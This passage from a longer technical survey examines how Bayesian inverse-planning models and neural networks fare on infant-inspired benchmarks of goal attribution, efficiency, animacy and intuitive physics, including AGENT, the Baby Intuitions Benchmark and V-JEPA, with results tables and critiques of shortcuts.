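Suppose an observer first thinks that goals A and B are equally likely. The agent takes three steps, each with a probability of 0.8 if the goal is A and 0.3 if it is B. The first step multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which makes A 73% likely. After the second step, A is 88% likely. After the third, the odds are 0.512 to 0.027, or about 19 to 1, and A is 95% likely. An agent heading for B would take one such step 30% of the time, but three in a row less than 3% of the time. The observer can also predict the next step by weighting its probability under each goal by how likely that goal is. If the fourth step has the same probabilities as the others, its overall probability is 0.95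 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 78%.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, applied this method to paths like those in the infant experiments on efficiency. Their model can attribute a simple goal, such as reaching the object, or a complex one, such as reaching the object by way of a particular point. It assigns complex goals a lower prior probability. If the agent has been jumping over an obstacle, the simple goal explains the jump, and the model assigns a high probability to a straight path once the obstacle is gone. If the agent has been making the same jump over nothing, the model infers that the agent probably wants to pass through some point on the curve, and it assigns about equal probability to the curved and straight paths. Infants in the two versions of the experiment showed the same pattern.

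The team also tested 16 adults, who watched a cartoon mouse run to a piece of cheese four times. In one condition, the mouse always went through the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box. The first run was compatible with heading straight for the cheese, but the later ones were not. After each run, the adults rated which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting place, and they became more confident in the indirect path each time. Bayes' rule predicts this gradual change, which is hard to explain if people simply deduce the goal from a principle of rationality.

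Noisy rationality accounts for random mistakes better than systematic ones, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may walk into a dead end, which noisy rationality would treat as a long series of unlikely random mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) therefore models agents that make partial plans and revise them as they go. The infant benchmarks hardly test whether a model can handle such systematic mistakes, because their agents are programs that rarely make them.

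### Four scenarios and the controls on them

In *AGENT*, Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) tested a planning model and a learned model on the same task. Their benchmark consists of 8,400 short animations in three dimensions, in which a sphere, cone or cube moves among walls, ramps, platforms and chasms. They combined these into 1,920 trials for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. As in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, the training trials show only expected endings. The benchmark has four scenarios:

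| Scenario | Familiarization | Ending labelled surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | The agent goes to one of two objects | It goes to the other object |
| Action efficiency | The agent gets past an obstacle to reach an object | It takes an inefficient or impossible path after the scene changes |
| Unobserved constraints | The agent jumps or swerves behind a screen | The screen falls and reveals nothing that justified the detour |
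| Cost-reward trade-offs | In separate clips, the agent makes more effort for one object than for another | Offered both, it goes to the one it made less effort for |

The last scenario follows a study of ten-month-olds and requires inferring how much an agent values two objects. Suppose easy, medium and hard obstacles take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to cross. The agent crosses a medium obstacle to reach the first object but gives up at a hard one, so that object must be worth between 2 and 3 units of effort to it. It crosses an easy obstacle to reach the second object but gives up at a medium one, so that object is worth between 1 and 2. The agent must therefore prefer the first object, even though it has never had to choose between them.

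Shu and colleagues divided the scenarios into 13 types of trial so that a simple rule which works for one type would fail on another. In two of the four preference types, a harder obstacle stands in front of the less preferred object at test, so an observer could get the right answer by predicting the easier route. In the other two, both objects are equally hard to reach, so the observer has to use the agent's preference. The objects' positions change in half of the test videos, so expecting the agent to return to the same place doesn't help overall.

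The efficiency types work in a similar way. In one type the obstacle disappears. In another it moves out of the way, so an observer who expects a jump whenever there is an obstacle in the scene will be wrong. Other types replace the obstacle with a smaller one or add a door or a bridge. In the fifth type, the surprising path goes straight through a solid wall, so an observer who always expects the straightest path will be wrong.

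To check the labels, the team asked 300 adults to rate how surprising a quarter of the test trials were, from 0 to 100. Ten people rated each trial, and nobody saw both endings. The average rating was higher for the surprising ending in every case, and a single adult's ratings put the two endings in the right order 91% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels match adult intuitions, but the paper reports no data from infants watching the clips. A model's high score therefore shows agreement with adults about scenes adapted from infant research.

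### BIPaCK and ToMnet-G

The planning model is called BIPaCK, for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge. It receives the position, size and colour of everything in the scene, along with a label that says whether each thing is an agent, an object or an obstacle. It rebuilds the scene roughly in a physics simulator, with every obstacle as a block and the agent and objects as balls. It then considers many guesses about gravity and friction, about how much the agent values each object and about how much it minds exertion. For each guess, a planner looks for the path that maximises:

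reward of the object reached − total effort along the path

BIPaCK gives a guess more weight the closer the path it predicts is to the one the agent took. It first weights its guesses using the training trials, then adjusts them to the individual agent using the familiarization clips. Its surprise score for a test clip is the average distance between the agent's path and the paths the weighted guesses predict.

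The learned model, ToMnet-G, adapts ToMnet to these scenes by adding a graph neural network. It receives the same labels and positions. Like ToMnet, it relies on a character embedding, which it combines with the opening state of the test clip to predict the agent's path. It has no planner or physics simulator. Its surprise score is the distance between the predicted and actual paths.

Shu and colleagues edited the hidden-obstacle clips for both models, removing the screen and filling in the hidden part of the path with a fitted curve. This seems to eliminate the need for the inference that the scenario tests, since the models only have to evaluate whether the path suits the obstacle that the screen had hidden.

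### Scores with a trial type or scenario left out

Shu and colleagues trained the models on all the trial types and then on reduced sets. In one test, they left out one type of trial from a scenario, trained on the rest of that scenario and tested on the missing type. In another, they left out a whole scenario and trained on the other three. These are the pairwise accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Observer | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward trade-offs | All |
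|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single adult | 95 | 91 | 92 | 87 | 91 |
| All types | ToMnet-G | 84 | 98 | 89 | 89 | 90 |
| All types | BIPaCK | 99 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| Tested type left out | ToMnet-G | 75 | 66 | 69 | 48 | 65 |
| Tested type left out | BIPaCK | 98 | 97 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| Tested scenario left out | ToMnet-G | 71 | 65 | 73 | 75 | 71 |
| Tested scenario left out | BIPaCK | 98 | 95 | 87 | 92 | 94 |

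With full training, ToMnet-G does about as well as a single adult. Leaving out part of the training lowers its score by 19 to 25 points, but lowers BIPaCK's by only two.

Even ToMnet-G's 84% on preferences with full training is misleading, because it gets 100% on both types where the less preferred object is behind a harder obstacle, but only 57% and 67% where the two objects are equally hard to reach. Shu and colleagues conclude that it uses the obstacle as a cue and does not reason about the agent's preferences. When the tested scenario is missing from training, it scores 95% and 88% on the preference types with the cue, and 37% and 63% on those without it. On cost-reward trade-offs, it scores 95% with the cue and 55% without. There are only about 37 test pairs per type on average, so most of the scores without the cue could be due to chance. The network seems to have learned to predict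 the easier option, much as the recurrent networks on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark predicted a move to the closer object.

ToMnet-G scored lowest, 5%, on the clips where the surprising path goes through a wall, after training only on the other types of efficiency trial. In 19 out of 20 comparisons, it gave a higher surprise rating to the path around the wall than to the path through it. In most of the other efficiency types, the way is clear at test and the agent goes straight, so the network had probably learned to predict straight paths. When it trained on the other three scenarios, with no efficiency trials, it scored 85% on the same clips. Those scenarios include agents getting past obstacles, and they also provided more training data. The type of clip a network trains on can therefore matter more than how closely the training scenario resembles the test.

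BIPaCK does worst on trials where the obstacle is smaller in the test than in the familiarization clips. It sometimes predicts that the agent will walk round a low wall when the agent actually jumps over it, because it estimates the relative effort of walking and jumping incorrectly. Its accuracy on these trials falls from 85% to 75% when the efficiency scenario is left out of training. In such cases, BIPaCK would do a further 10 to 15% worse if it ignored the familiarization clips, so it does learn something about the individual agent.

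BIPaCK's steady scores are much less surprising given that its program already includes the assumptions that agents weigh reward against effort and that walls are solid. Leaving a scenario out of training can't remove these assumptions, and the training data only help set quantities such as the effort a jump takes. ToMnet-G has to learn both the assumptions and the quantities from 1,920 trials, whereas the original ToMnet was trained on 32 million samples. The experiment shows that a planner helps a great deal when data are scarce, but it provides little evidence about how a network would do with far more varied training.

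Shu and colleagues say that training from scratch on their dataset alone will not work, and that a model needs additional knowledge, either built in or learned from other data. They also point out that BIPaCK depends on an accurate description of the scene and a ready-made physics simulator, which it might not have in the real world.

### A Bayesian model of preference and efficiency

A year later, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied inverse planning to the Baby Intuitions Benchmark in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. The model is hierarchical because it infers an agent's goal in the current clip and also keeps estimates of the agent's lasting preferences and efficiency, which carry over from one clip to the next.

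The model starts with no view about which object an agent prefers. After some clips, its expectation follows a simple rule:

probability that the agent chooses an object next = (times it has chosen that object + 1) / (number of choices seen + number of objects)

If an agent has chosen the red object over the blue one eight times out of eight, the model assigns a probability of 9/10 to it choosing red again. For a new agent, the probability is 1/2, so the model avoids attributing one agent's preference to another, which most of the networks failed to do. If walls enclose the preferred object, the model removes it from the options, rescales the remaining probabilities, and predicts that the agent will choose the other object.

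The *β* in the noisily rational policy measures the agent's efficiency. The model considers five values from 0.2 to 0.8, with a weak initial assumption that agents are more efficient than random. In the earlier example, an agent can step only left or right, and a wrong step leaves it two units worse off. An agent with *β* = 0.8 takes the wrong step 17% of the time, and one with *β* = 0.2 does so 40% of the time. Each wrong step therefore favours the lower value by about 2.4 to 1, and five of them favour it by nearly 80 to 1. After eight clips of pointless wandering, the model no longer rates another detour as very surprising.

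This explains wandering differently from Baker and colleagues, who modeled the agent as wanting to pass through a particular point. An agent that wants to pass through a point should do so again from a new starting place, while an inefficient agent should wander somewhere else. The benchmark's pairwise test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The model judges a test clip by three measures of surprise: how far its belief about the goal shifts during the clip, how far its belief about the agent's efficiency shifts, and how improbable the least expected observation is. A small classifier turns each measure into a plausibility score between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the three scores. In the preference example, the model's belief that red is the goal rises from 0.9 to about 1 if the agent goes to red, a shift of about 0.1, and falls to about 0 if the agent goes to blue,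 a shift of about 0.9. The classifier for this measure sets the boundary between plausible and implausible at a shift of about 0.5, so it rates the first clip as plausible and the second as implausible.

Hein and Diepold divide the benchmark into six tasks and report that the model scores 99.7% on preference, 99.2% on multi-agent, 99.7% on inaccessible goal, 95.8% on efficient agent, 96.6% on inefficient agent and 98.5% on instrumental action. It also scores 97.0% when a barrier is harmless and 99.7% when the barrier blocks the object. Their video transformer does slightly better on efficient agent, at 98.3%, but the model is better at telling agents apart, tracking their preferences and identifying when a key is necessary.

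### What the designers supplied

Hein and Diepold caution that the model needs symbolic states and that its designers engineered it for tasks like these. The model reads files that list the position and identity of each agent, object and wall, so it doesn't have to find the agent in a picture. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a variant that converts three-dimensional observations into symbols performed similarly on another version of the benchmark, but they give no scores.

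Bortoletto and colleagues exclude the model from their comparison because they object to its strong assumptions and its tailored definition of surprise, which relies on classifiers trained on synthetic data that resemble the test set. According to the appendix to the model's paper, the team did generate 220 episodes similar to the evaluation episodes, because the benchmark's training clips contain no implausible endings to tune against. The team therefore used examples of violations to set this model's thresholds before testing, which was not done for the networks.

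The objection is a fair reason not to rank the model alongside the networks, though part of it also applies to IRENE, the network of Bortoletto and colleagues, which reads the same kind of file. The tuning may also matter less than it seems, because it only changes how much each of the three measures counts. If the classifier used a single measure, tuning could not change which clip of a pair counts as less plausible. The two clips in a preference pair differ mainly in the goal measure, so the tuning probably contributes little to the 99.7%, though it may contribute more on tasks where the measures disagree. Testing each measure separately would settle this, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left that for later work.

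The list of possible goals seems a more important advantage. This model considers only objects as goals, so it never has to decide whether the agent prefers an object or a place. The familiarization clips of the preference task fit either explanation. If the designers had listed places instead, the same inference would have predicted a return to the old location, as BC-MLP did, and the score would have been close to zero. BIPaCK makes the same assumption. The high preference scores therefore depend on a choice the designers made before the model saw any clips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also programmed in what the key does, which infants had to work out from the clips.

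The two planning models show that a model that can distinguish agents from objects can solve nearly all the tasks in both benchmarks by assuming that agents pursue objects efficiently. The clips therefore contain enough information for an observer with the right assumptions, so unsolvable tests don't explain the networks' failures. A few quantities, such as an agent's efficiency and favourite object, are also enough to predict behaviour in scenes with very different layouts, which supports the view that goals are a compact way to summarise behaviour. These results don't show that a learner would discover goals, because people wrote them into both models.

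### Whether to build the assumption in

The practical argument for building in rational planning is that the model can adapt to change. Baker and colleagues note that a model which learns what agents do in each situation needs many observations and can fail when a wall moves, whereas a planner calculates a new route. Models with built-in planning are also easier to interpret, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can read off which goal their model attributes to an agent and with what probability. They acknowledge that building in planning takes more work at the start, and that the work grows as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

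*Dangerous Ground* reports that infants between 12 and 15 months expect agents to minimise danger, and that they infer how much an agent values a goal from the danger it accepts to reach it. The agents in the study never came to harm, so the infants could not have learned the danger by watching them. The paper suggests that infants have a model of how others plan and use it to work backwards from an agent's actions to what the agent values. If one-year-olds do something like this inverse planning, it may be sensible to build the same ability into machines.

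But infants who have an ability at 12 months may have learned it in the first 11. Liu and Spelke (2016) treat the origins of the ability as an open question in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*. Three-month-olds also seem to make fewer assumptions than are built into the planning models. According to Woo, they can learn that a person is reaching for a particular object or for a particular place, and they don't expect one more than the other. Both planning models rule out places from the start. If infants come to favour objects only later, they may learn to do so from experience, and a machine could perhaps learn to as well.

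A fixed assumption of rationality also leads to errors when people don't act rationally. They forget things, give in to temptation and plan badly, often in predictable ways. Mao and colleagues mention the view that networks trained directly on behaviour pick up some of this irrationality without anyone describing it. A noisily rational model would treat a mistake as random unless its designers had anticipated that kind of mistake.

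ToMnet-G was trained on very narrow data, so its failure doesn't refute the idea that a network could learn to expect rational action from broader data. Shu and colleagues suggest that better architectures or earlier training on a wider range of physical scenes might help. The video transformer learned to predict the right object on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark without a planner, though perhaps for a narrower reason than goal attribution. AGENT's held-out scenarios would be a good test for a network with broader training, especially the trials where both objects are equally hard to reach, because it would be difficult to score well on those by always predicting the easier option.

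## Telling agents from inanimate objects with and without labels

Infants have to work out which entity in a scene is the agent before they can predict its behaviour. The planning models need the agent to be specified in advance, and most of the networks tested on the infant benchmarks were given either a label for the agent or clips in which little else moves.

Suppose that something has moved to one of two objects, and the objects have then swapped places. An observer who isn't sure whether the thing is an agent should allow for both possibilities:

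P(same object) = P(agent) × P(same object, if an agent) + P(not an agent) × P(same object, if not an agent)

If each object is labeled as an agent or an inanimate object, the model only has to learn how each kind behaves. Without labels, it also has to infer the kind from appearance or movement.

### Icons with and without an animacy label

*From Infants to AI* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) measured how much such a label helps a network. The scenes are still pictures made of icons, with an actor and two objects, such as a cake and a bag. The actor is either animate, like a girl or a dog, or inanimate, like a suitcase or a book. After the actor has been at one of the objects, the objects swap places, and the network predicts whether the actor will be on the left or the right in the next picture. Animate actors follow the object to its new place, while inanimate actors go back to the old place.

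An image model first turns each picture into words, such as "cake, bag, girl". BERT, a language model, then takes the words for the whole sequence as input and outputs "left" or "right". Treger and Ullman trained two versions that differ only in the description of the actor, which is "animate girl" in one and "girl" in the other.

They also used a longer sequence of five pictures, which shows what the actor did after the first swap and then presents the same actor with new objects. The network can therefore see how an unfamiliar actor behaves before it has to predict anything. These are the average accuracies over 15 runs, in per cent:

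| Task | Training examples | With label | Without label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pictures, familiar actors | 320 | 100 | about 80 |
| Three pictures, familiar actors | 1,280 | 100 | about 87 |
| Five pictures, familiar actors | 640 | nearly 100 | 56 |
| The same, after a second round of training | 640 more | 100 | 75 |
| Five pictures, new actors, after a second round of training | 640 more | 100 | 65 |

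Treger and Ullman conclude that a network learns faster and more accurately when it can use a concept that infants acquire early. They suggest that a network needs more data to learn a more complex function, and that the label helps by splitting one complex problem into two simpler ones.

### What the label gives away

Under the experimenters' rule, an animate actor always goes to the same object and an inanimate one never does. The formula above then reduces to P(agent), so predicting where the actor will go amounts to deciding whether it is animate. The labelled network receives that information as input.

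The model can predict correctly from sides alone, without keeping track of the objects. Because the objects swap places before the prediction, animate actors always change sides and inanimate actors always stay on the same side. The test uses objects not seen in training, but this hardly makes it more difficult, since a rule about sides works with any objects. The perfect scores are therefore not evidence of goal attribution. Leaving the objects where they were in half of the sequences would rule out this shortcut.

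Treger and Ullman describe the labels as arbitrary markers, no more informative at first than "goo" and "not goo". In the conference version of *From Infants to AI*, they report similar results when they replaced the words with codes of zeros and ones. So the labelled network's success did not depend on what BERT had learned about the word "animate" from human text. But any marker that sorted the actors into the same two groups should have helped as much, so the experiment shows that labelling the relevant category helps, whatever that category is.

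The rule for inanimate actors isn't based on what infants expect, either. In Woodward's control condition, infants did not look longer when an inanimate object went to the other toy, so they may have had no expectation about it. The rule also isn't based on how real inanimate objects behave, since objects like suitcases don't move by themselves.

### How the unlabelled network beats chance

In the three-picture task, the same actors appear in training and at test, so the unlabelled network could memorise whether each actor changes sides without grouping the actors into kinds. If it memorised 60% of the actors and guessed for the rest, it would score 80%. If it memorised 74%, it would score 87%.

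Memorising doesn't help with new actors, so the 65% is more interesting. Averaged over 15 runs with 160 test examples each, it is too far above 50% to be luck. The network may have learned something from how the actor behaved earlier in the sequence. It may also have drawn on BERT's earlier training on human text, which presumably led BERT to represent "girl" as more similar to "boy" than to "suitcase".

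Treger and Ullman checked that the networks started at chance, but that doesn't rule out this second explanation. BERT could distinguish people from luggage at the start and still score 50% until it learned which of them changes sides. The version with zeros and ones is a better control, although Treger and Ullman report only that its results were similar.

Using the actor's earlier behaviour is hard because the network has to combine three facts: the side the actor was on first, the side it was on after the swap, and the side it is on with the new objects. The actor will change sides again if the first two sides differ and stay if they match. Assuming that left and right are balanced, any two of these facts leave the answer at 50:50, so learning part of the rule doesn't improve the network's predictions. The labelled network needs only the label and the actor's latest position. This difference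 supports Treger and Ullman's explanation in terms of complexity, but it also makes the unlabelled network's low score weak evidence about animacy as such, because a few hundred examples may be too few to learn a three-part rule.

Treger and Ullman also claim that early concepts shape what a network represents internally. Their evidence is that the labelled network performs better with new actors, but it receives labels for those actors too. They did not examine either network's internal activity. One way to do so would be to freeze the unlabelled network and test whether a simple readout can separate new animate actors from new inanimate ones.

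### Learning the label from movement

Infants don't learn from labeled datasets, so Treger and Ullman also tested whether a network could learn animacy from movement. They cite a 2005 study by Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon, in which five-month-olds saw a box start to move by itself. When the box then went repeatedly to one of two objects, the infants expected it to keep going to that object.

In the corresponding experiment, each sequence starts with two extra pictures. Animate actors change position between them, and inanimate actors don't. One network learns to classify the actors as animate or inanimate from these pictures, and its classification serves as the label for the prediction task. Another network receives all seven pictures and has to predict the actor's side directly.

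The classifier was perfect after 320 training examples, and the prediction stage needed another 640 to become nearly perfect. The network without the intermediate step scored about 60% with 640 examples, 74% with 1,280 and 85% with the largest set.

The classifier was trained on correct answers about which actors were animate, so it did not discover animacy through prediction. The designers still supplied the label, but as the network's training target instead of its input. They had also decided in advance that it should learn about self-propelled movement. The network that received all seven pictures had to learn on its own that an actor's early movement was relevant to its later choices, and it was still improving as the amount of data grew.

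Its scores also depend a good deal on training details. With 1,280 examples, a preprint of the paper reports only chance accuracy, while the conference version reports 74%. Treger and Ullman say they did not tune the settings exhaustively. These results therefore support the claim that a network needs much less data if someone has already picked out the right category, but they don't show that a network trained on prediction would fail to find the category with more data.

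Two still pictures also leave out most of the cues that make movement look alive. According to *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*, the strongest cues for adults include self-propulsion, sudden changes of speed or direction without contact, and a body aligned with its direction of travel. The only trace of these cues in the icon sequences is the change in the actor's position between the two pictures.

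In another experiment, the label names the actor's goal, as in "girl with goal cake", so the labelled network only has to find the cake. It scored 100%, while the network without the label reached about 82%. When the actors and goals were new, the labelled network was almost perfect immediately, whereas the unlabelled one started again from chance, which Treger and Ullman describe as limited transfer. But even an ideal observer would start from chance, because a single picture gives no clue to what an unfamiliar girl wants. The unlabelled network did learn the new actors' goals faster than it had learned the first ones, which is about the only kind of transfer this task allows.

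A model can also distinguish animate from inanimate actors without using the distinction to predict their behaviour. A later version of the paper reports that eight large vision-language models classified the actors as animate or inanimate with 98% accuracy on average, but six of them predicted the animate actors' behaviour with only 35% to 53% accuracy.

Training with labels also doesn't guarantee that a network will draw the boundary between animate and inanimate things where people do. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) studied objects shaped like animals, which people tend to see as animal-like. Image networks acquired this bias only when their training explicitly included such objects, and training on the general distinction between animate and inanimate things was not enough. The human boundary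 isn't obviously better for prediction, though, since a cow-shaped mug behaves the same way as other mugs.

### A shape that moves itself or gets pushed

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a moving shape is not always an agent. The clips show a grid world like the one in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, but most contain several agents. The team did not run the earlier models on the new benchmark, partly because several of those models predict the position of a single agent.

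The benchmark has eight tasks of 1,000 episodes each, in the same format as the older benchmark. The last column gives the pairwise accuracy of the team's own model in per cent:

| Task | Familiarization | Ending labelled unexpected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, social | An agent goes up to one of two others | It copies the movements of the other one | 38.6 |
| Approach, instrumental | The same | It copies the movements of the one it went up to, but these could also serve to reach an object | 50.2 |
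| Goal, agent | A shape starts moving by itself and goes to one of two objects | It goes to the other object, in the old place | 40.8 |
| Goal, object | A shape moves only after touching a spinner | It goes to the same object, in a new place | 53.5 |
| True belief | An agent fetches an object from one room | It returns to that room after seeing the object move | 97.5 |
| False belief | The same | It goes to the new room without having seen the object move | 2.4 |
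| Helping | One agent removes a barrier for another, and a third does nothing | The agent that got help goes to the idle one | 60.7 |
| Hindering | One agent puts a barrier in another's way, and a third does nothing | The blocked agent goes to the one that blocked it | 58.3 |

Li and colleagues based these tasks on infant studies but report no data from infants watching the clips. The approach tasks are based partly on unpublished research.

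Their model is a transformer that predicts the next frame from the preceding test frames and one randomly chosen familiarization trial. It trains on background clips from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and on twelve new sets of background clips. It never receives coordinates or labels.

On the older benchmark, this model scores 73.7% on the preference task and 96.0% on the repeated detour. Like Hein and Diepold's video transformer, it shares both expectations that 11-month-olds reliably showed. It learned only by predicting pixels, while their model also trained on the agent's position. So on a simple grid, predicting pixels can be enough for a model to expect an agent to go to the same object, at least with this larger set of training clips.

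The two goal tasks test whether that expectation is limited to agents. During familiarization, a shape goes to one of two objects while a spinner turns nearby. The shape either starts by itself or moves only after contact with the spinner. At test, the objects have swapped places, and a grey square hides the start of the movement. An observer who remembers how the shape started moving should expect a self-moving shape to go to the same object and a pushed shape to go to the same place.

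The two tasks have opposite labels, and Li and colleagues say that the two videos in a pair share their familiarization. A model that ignored how the shape had started to move would therefore favour the same object equally often in both tasks, so its two scores would add up to about 100%. The total would be higher if the model made the right distinction.

The actual total is 94.3%. The model favoured the same object in 40.8% of the pairs with a self-moving shape and in 46.5% of the pairs with a pushed one. If anything, its expectation was slightly more object-based for the pushed shape. In both cases it leaned towards the old place.

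This is surprising because the model scores 73.7% on the preference task, where the objects also swap places. The spinner may explain the result. The background clips show objects that move when a spinner touches them and stop when they hit a wall, so the model may predict a similar path in a scene with a spinner. Whatever the reason, its expectation about objects doesn't carry over to a similar scene, so it probably hasn't learned a general rule about agents.

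The evidence may also have been missing from the model's input. The model processes only every 25th frame, and usually no more than 20 frames from each trial. The contact with the spinner could easily fall between two of these frames, although the shape's starting position might still reveal what happened. One would want to train the model on every frame around the moment the shape starts to move before concluding that predicting frames doesn't teach the distinction.

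The belief scores add up to 99.9%, so the model makes nearly the same prediction whether or not the agent saw the object move. It expects the agent to go wherever the object is now. ToMnet did better on its own false-belief test, but a model could get the right answer there by ignoring distant squares, a shortcut that would not work here. Li and colleagues suggest that their model may not have understood that walls and screens limit what an agent can see.

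Helping and hindering are the only paired tasks on which the model scores above chance on both. A rule such as "approach the agent that did something" can't explain both results, because it would succeed with helpers and fail with hinderers. In some predicted frames, the model seems to have identified the right agent but drawn the approaching agent in the wrong position. Still, scores of about 60% are only modest evidence that the model understands who helped.

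The model behind these results predicts frames fairly well, with an average squared pixel error on validation clips of about a fifth of the difference between one frame and the next. A model can evidently predict this well without learning which shapes move themselves.

### Networks that predict the motion of everything

In *Animate Agent World Modeling Benchmark*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict movements rather than pixels in a simulated room with two robots and three movable objects, such as a jug and a backpack. For each robot and object, the networks receive three numbers for position and four for rotation, but no label for whether it is animate. In more than 45,000 trials, the robots fetch objects, chase or copy each other, wander, or stand still. The objects should move only when a robot moves them.

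These scenes are a better test of animacy than most grid worlds. Objects sometimes move and robots sometimes don't, so "whatever is moving now" is not a reliable definition of an agent. After observing the start of a trial, a network predicts the rest, which may be more than 250 steps. Cross and colleagues then check which objects moved in the prediction:

precision = objects correctly predicted to move / all objects predicted to move

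recall = objects correctly predicted to move / all objects that actually moved

A transformer had high recall but low precision, because it predicted constant movement even for untouched objects. One version of Dreamer, a system that learns to predict its surroundings, had the best balance of the two. In its predictions, untouched objects stayed nearly as still as in those of a reference model that received the true final state of the scene in advance. So some networks trained only on motion learn to treat robots and objects differently.

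The networks may not have learned this from how the things move. The input is a list of 35 numbers, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling the order of the entities. If the robots always come first, their place in the list works as a label, and the network only has to learn that the first 14 numbers change differently from the rest. Shuffling the entities in every trial would remove this clue. A network can also correctly predict that objects stay still by predicting that anything at rest stays at rest, although it would then be wrong about objects that a robot later picks up.

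The networks were much worse at predicting what the robots were trying to do. In the relevant trials, a robot that picks up an object always delivers it to a fixed observer. None of the ordinary networks predicted the delivery in more than half of these trials. They often predicted that the robot would continue its previous movement or stay where it was. Their scores rose sharply when they were given another five steps, by which time the robot had already started a delivery that took about 16 steps on average. This suggests that they were extending a visible movement and had not inferred a goal from the pickup.

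*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) tested where a learner looks when it controls its own view and learns to predict what it sees. In one test, it could look at animate agents or at agents that moved like random noise. A learner rewarded for improving its predictions spent much more time looking at the animate agents. One rewarded for prediction error kept looking at the noise, because noise never becomes predictable.

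This preference appeared without labels for the agents, so the result shows how a learner might come to attend to agents before it has a concept of them. But the learner was drawn to behaviour it was still learning to predict. It would presumably have attended to a complicated machine as well, and would have stopped attending to an agent once the agent's behaviour became easy to predict.

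## Video predictors trained on natural video

Networks trained on ordinary video offer a stronger test of whether prediction is enough than networks trained on purpose-built scenes, because nothing in ordinary video marks out the agents. The best-known results with these networks concern the physics of objects, but the same method could test expectations about agents.

### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

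Garrido and colleagues study V-JEPA (video joint-embedding predictive architecture), a network that learns from clips of up to three seconds, each reduced to 16 frames. Training hides large blocks of the picture throughout the clip, and the network has to predict an encoded description of the hidden blocks, not their pixels.

An encoder turns the visible part into numbers, and a predictor uses these to estimate the description of the hidden part. A second encoder, which receives the complete clip, supplies the target:

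training loss = ‖ predictor(encoder(visible part)) − target encoder(hidden part) ‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. If the predictor outputs 0.2 and 0.7 and the target is 0.3 and 0.4, the loss is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

A network that sets its own training targets could predict them perfectly if its encoder gave every clip the same description, but the network would then be useless. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) call this failure collapse in *LeWorldModel*. V-JEPA avoids it by making the second encoder a slow-moving copy of the first. After each training step, the copy's weights become a weighted average of their old values and the first encoder's current ones. According to Maes and colleagues, little theory yet explains why this works.

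Testing needs no further training. The same kind of distance, now measured on the frames that come next, is the network's surprise:

surprise at time *t* = ‖ predictor(encoder(*C* frames from time *t*)) − target encoder(next *M* frames) ‖₁

The network computes a surprise value at each position as it moves along the clip, and the clip's surprise score is the average of these values. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark uses the maximum instead. Garrido and colleagues found that the average worked better for comparing two matched videos and the maximum for judging a video on its own. The differences in surprise between matched videos are small. On one benchmark, a typical video had an average surprise of about 0.56, and making an object vanish raised it by about 0.008. Unrelated videos differed by more than that, so the matched pairs are essential.

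### What V-JEPA learned about objects

The team used three benchmarks of possible and impossible events: IntPhys and GRASP, which are simulated, and InfLevel-lab, which is filmed. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal models of the time, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to answer in text which video was impossible.

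Untrained networks are a better baseline than 50%, because some of the pairs differ in ways that even a random network picks up. The next table compares 20 untrained networks with five training runs of a smaller V-JEPA. It lists the properties on which training made a reliable difference, with accuracies in per cent:

| Benchmark | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Objects don't appear or vanish | 85.7 | 51.4 |
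| IntPhys | Objects follow continuous paths | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Objects don't appear or vanish | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Objects follow continuous paths | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Objects need support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Unsupported objects fall | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Inanimate objects don't change course by themselves | 62.0 | 54.3 |
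| InfLevel-lab | Objects don't appear or vanish | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Training V-JEPA made no reliable difference to its results for constant colour, solidity or collisions on GRASP, or for gravity and solidity on InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab tests depend on an earlier clip that introduces the objects, but V-JEPA can't use that clip because it processes only three or four seconds at a time.

The scores are somewhat inflated because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave the best result for each property, while infants' results are not adjusted this way. But V-JEPA's scores fell only slightly when they fixed the context at two frames for every test.

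The kind of footage mattered a great deal, and more than the amount. Instructional videos, such as cooking tutorials, gave the best results, and clips of human activities such as basketball also led to above-chance scores. Training only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing, left the network almost at chance. With 128 hours of instructional video, accuracy was still above 70% on every IntPhys property, and a network with only 115 million parameters scored over 85%. But each network trained on the equivalent of 30 years of video, so it went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times.

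Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire an intuitive understanding of physics without hardwired core knowledge. The evidence is fairly strong for learning that objects persist and keep their shape, since no part of the network explicitly represents objects and none of the training clips came from the tests. It is weaker for learning about interactions between objects.

### Checking whether the surprise is about the violation

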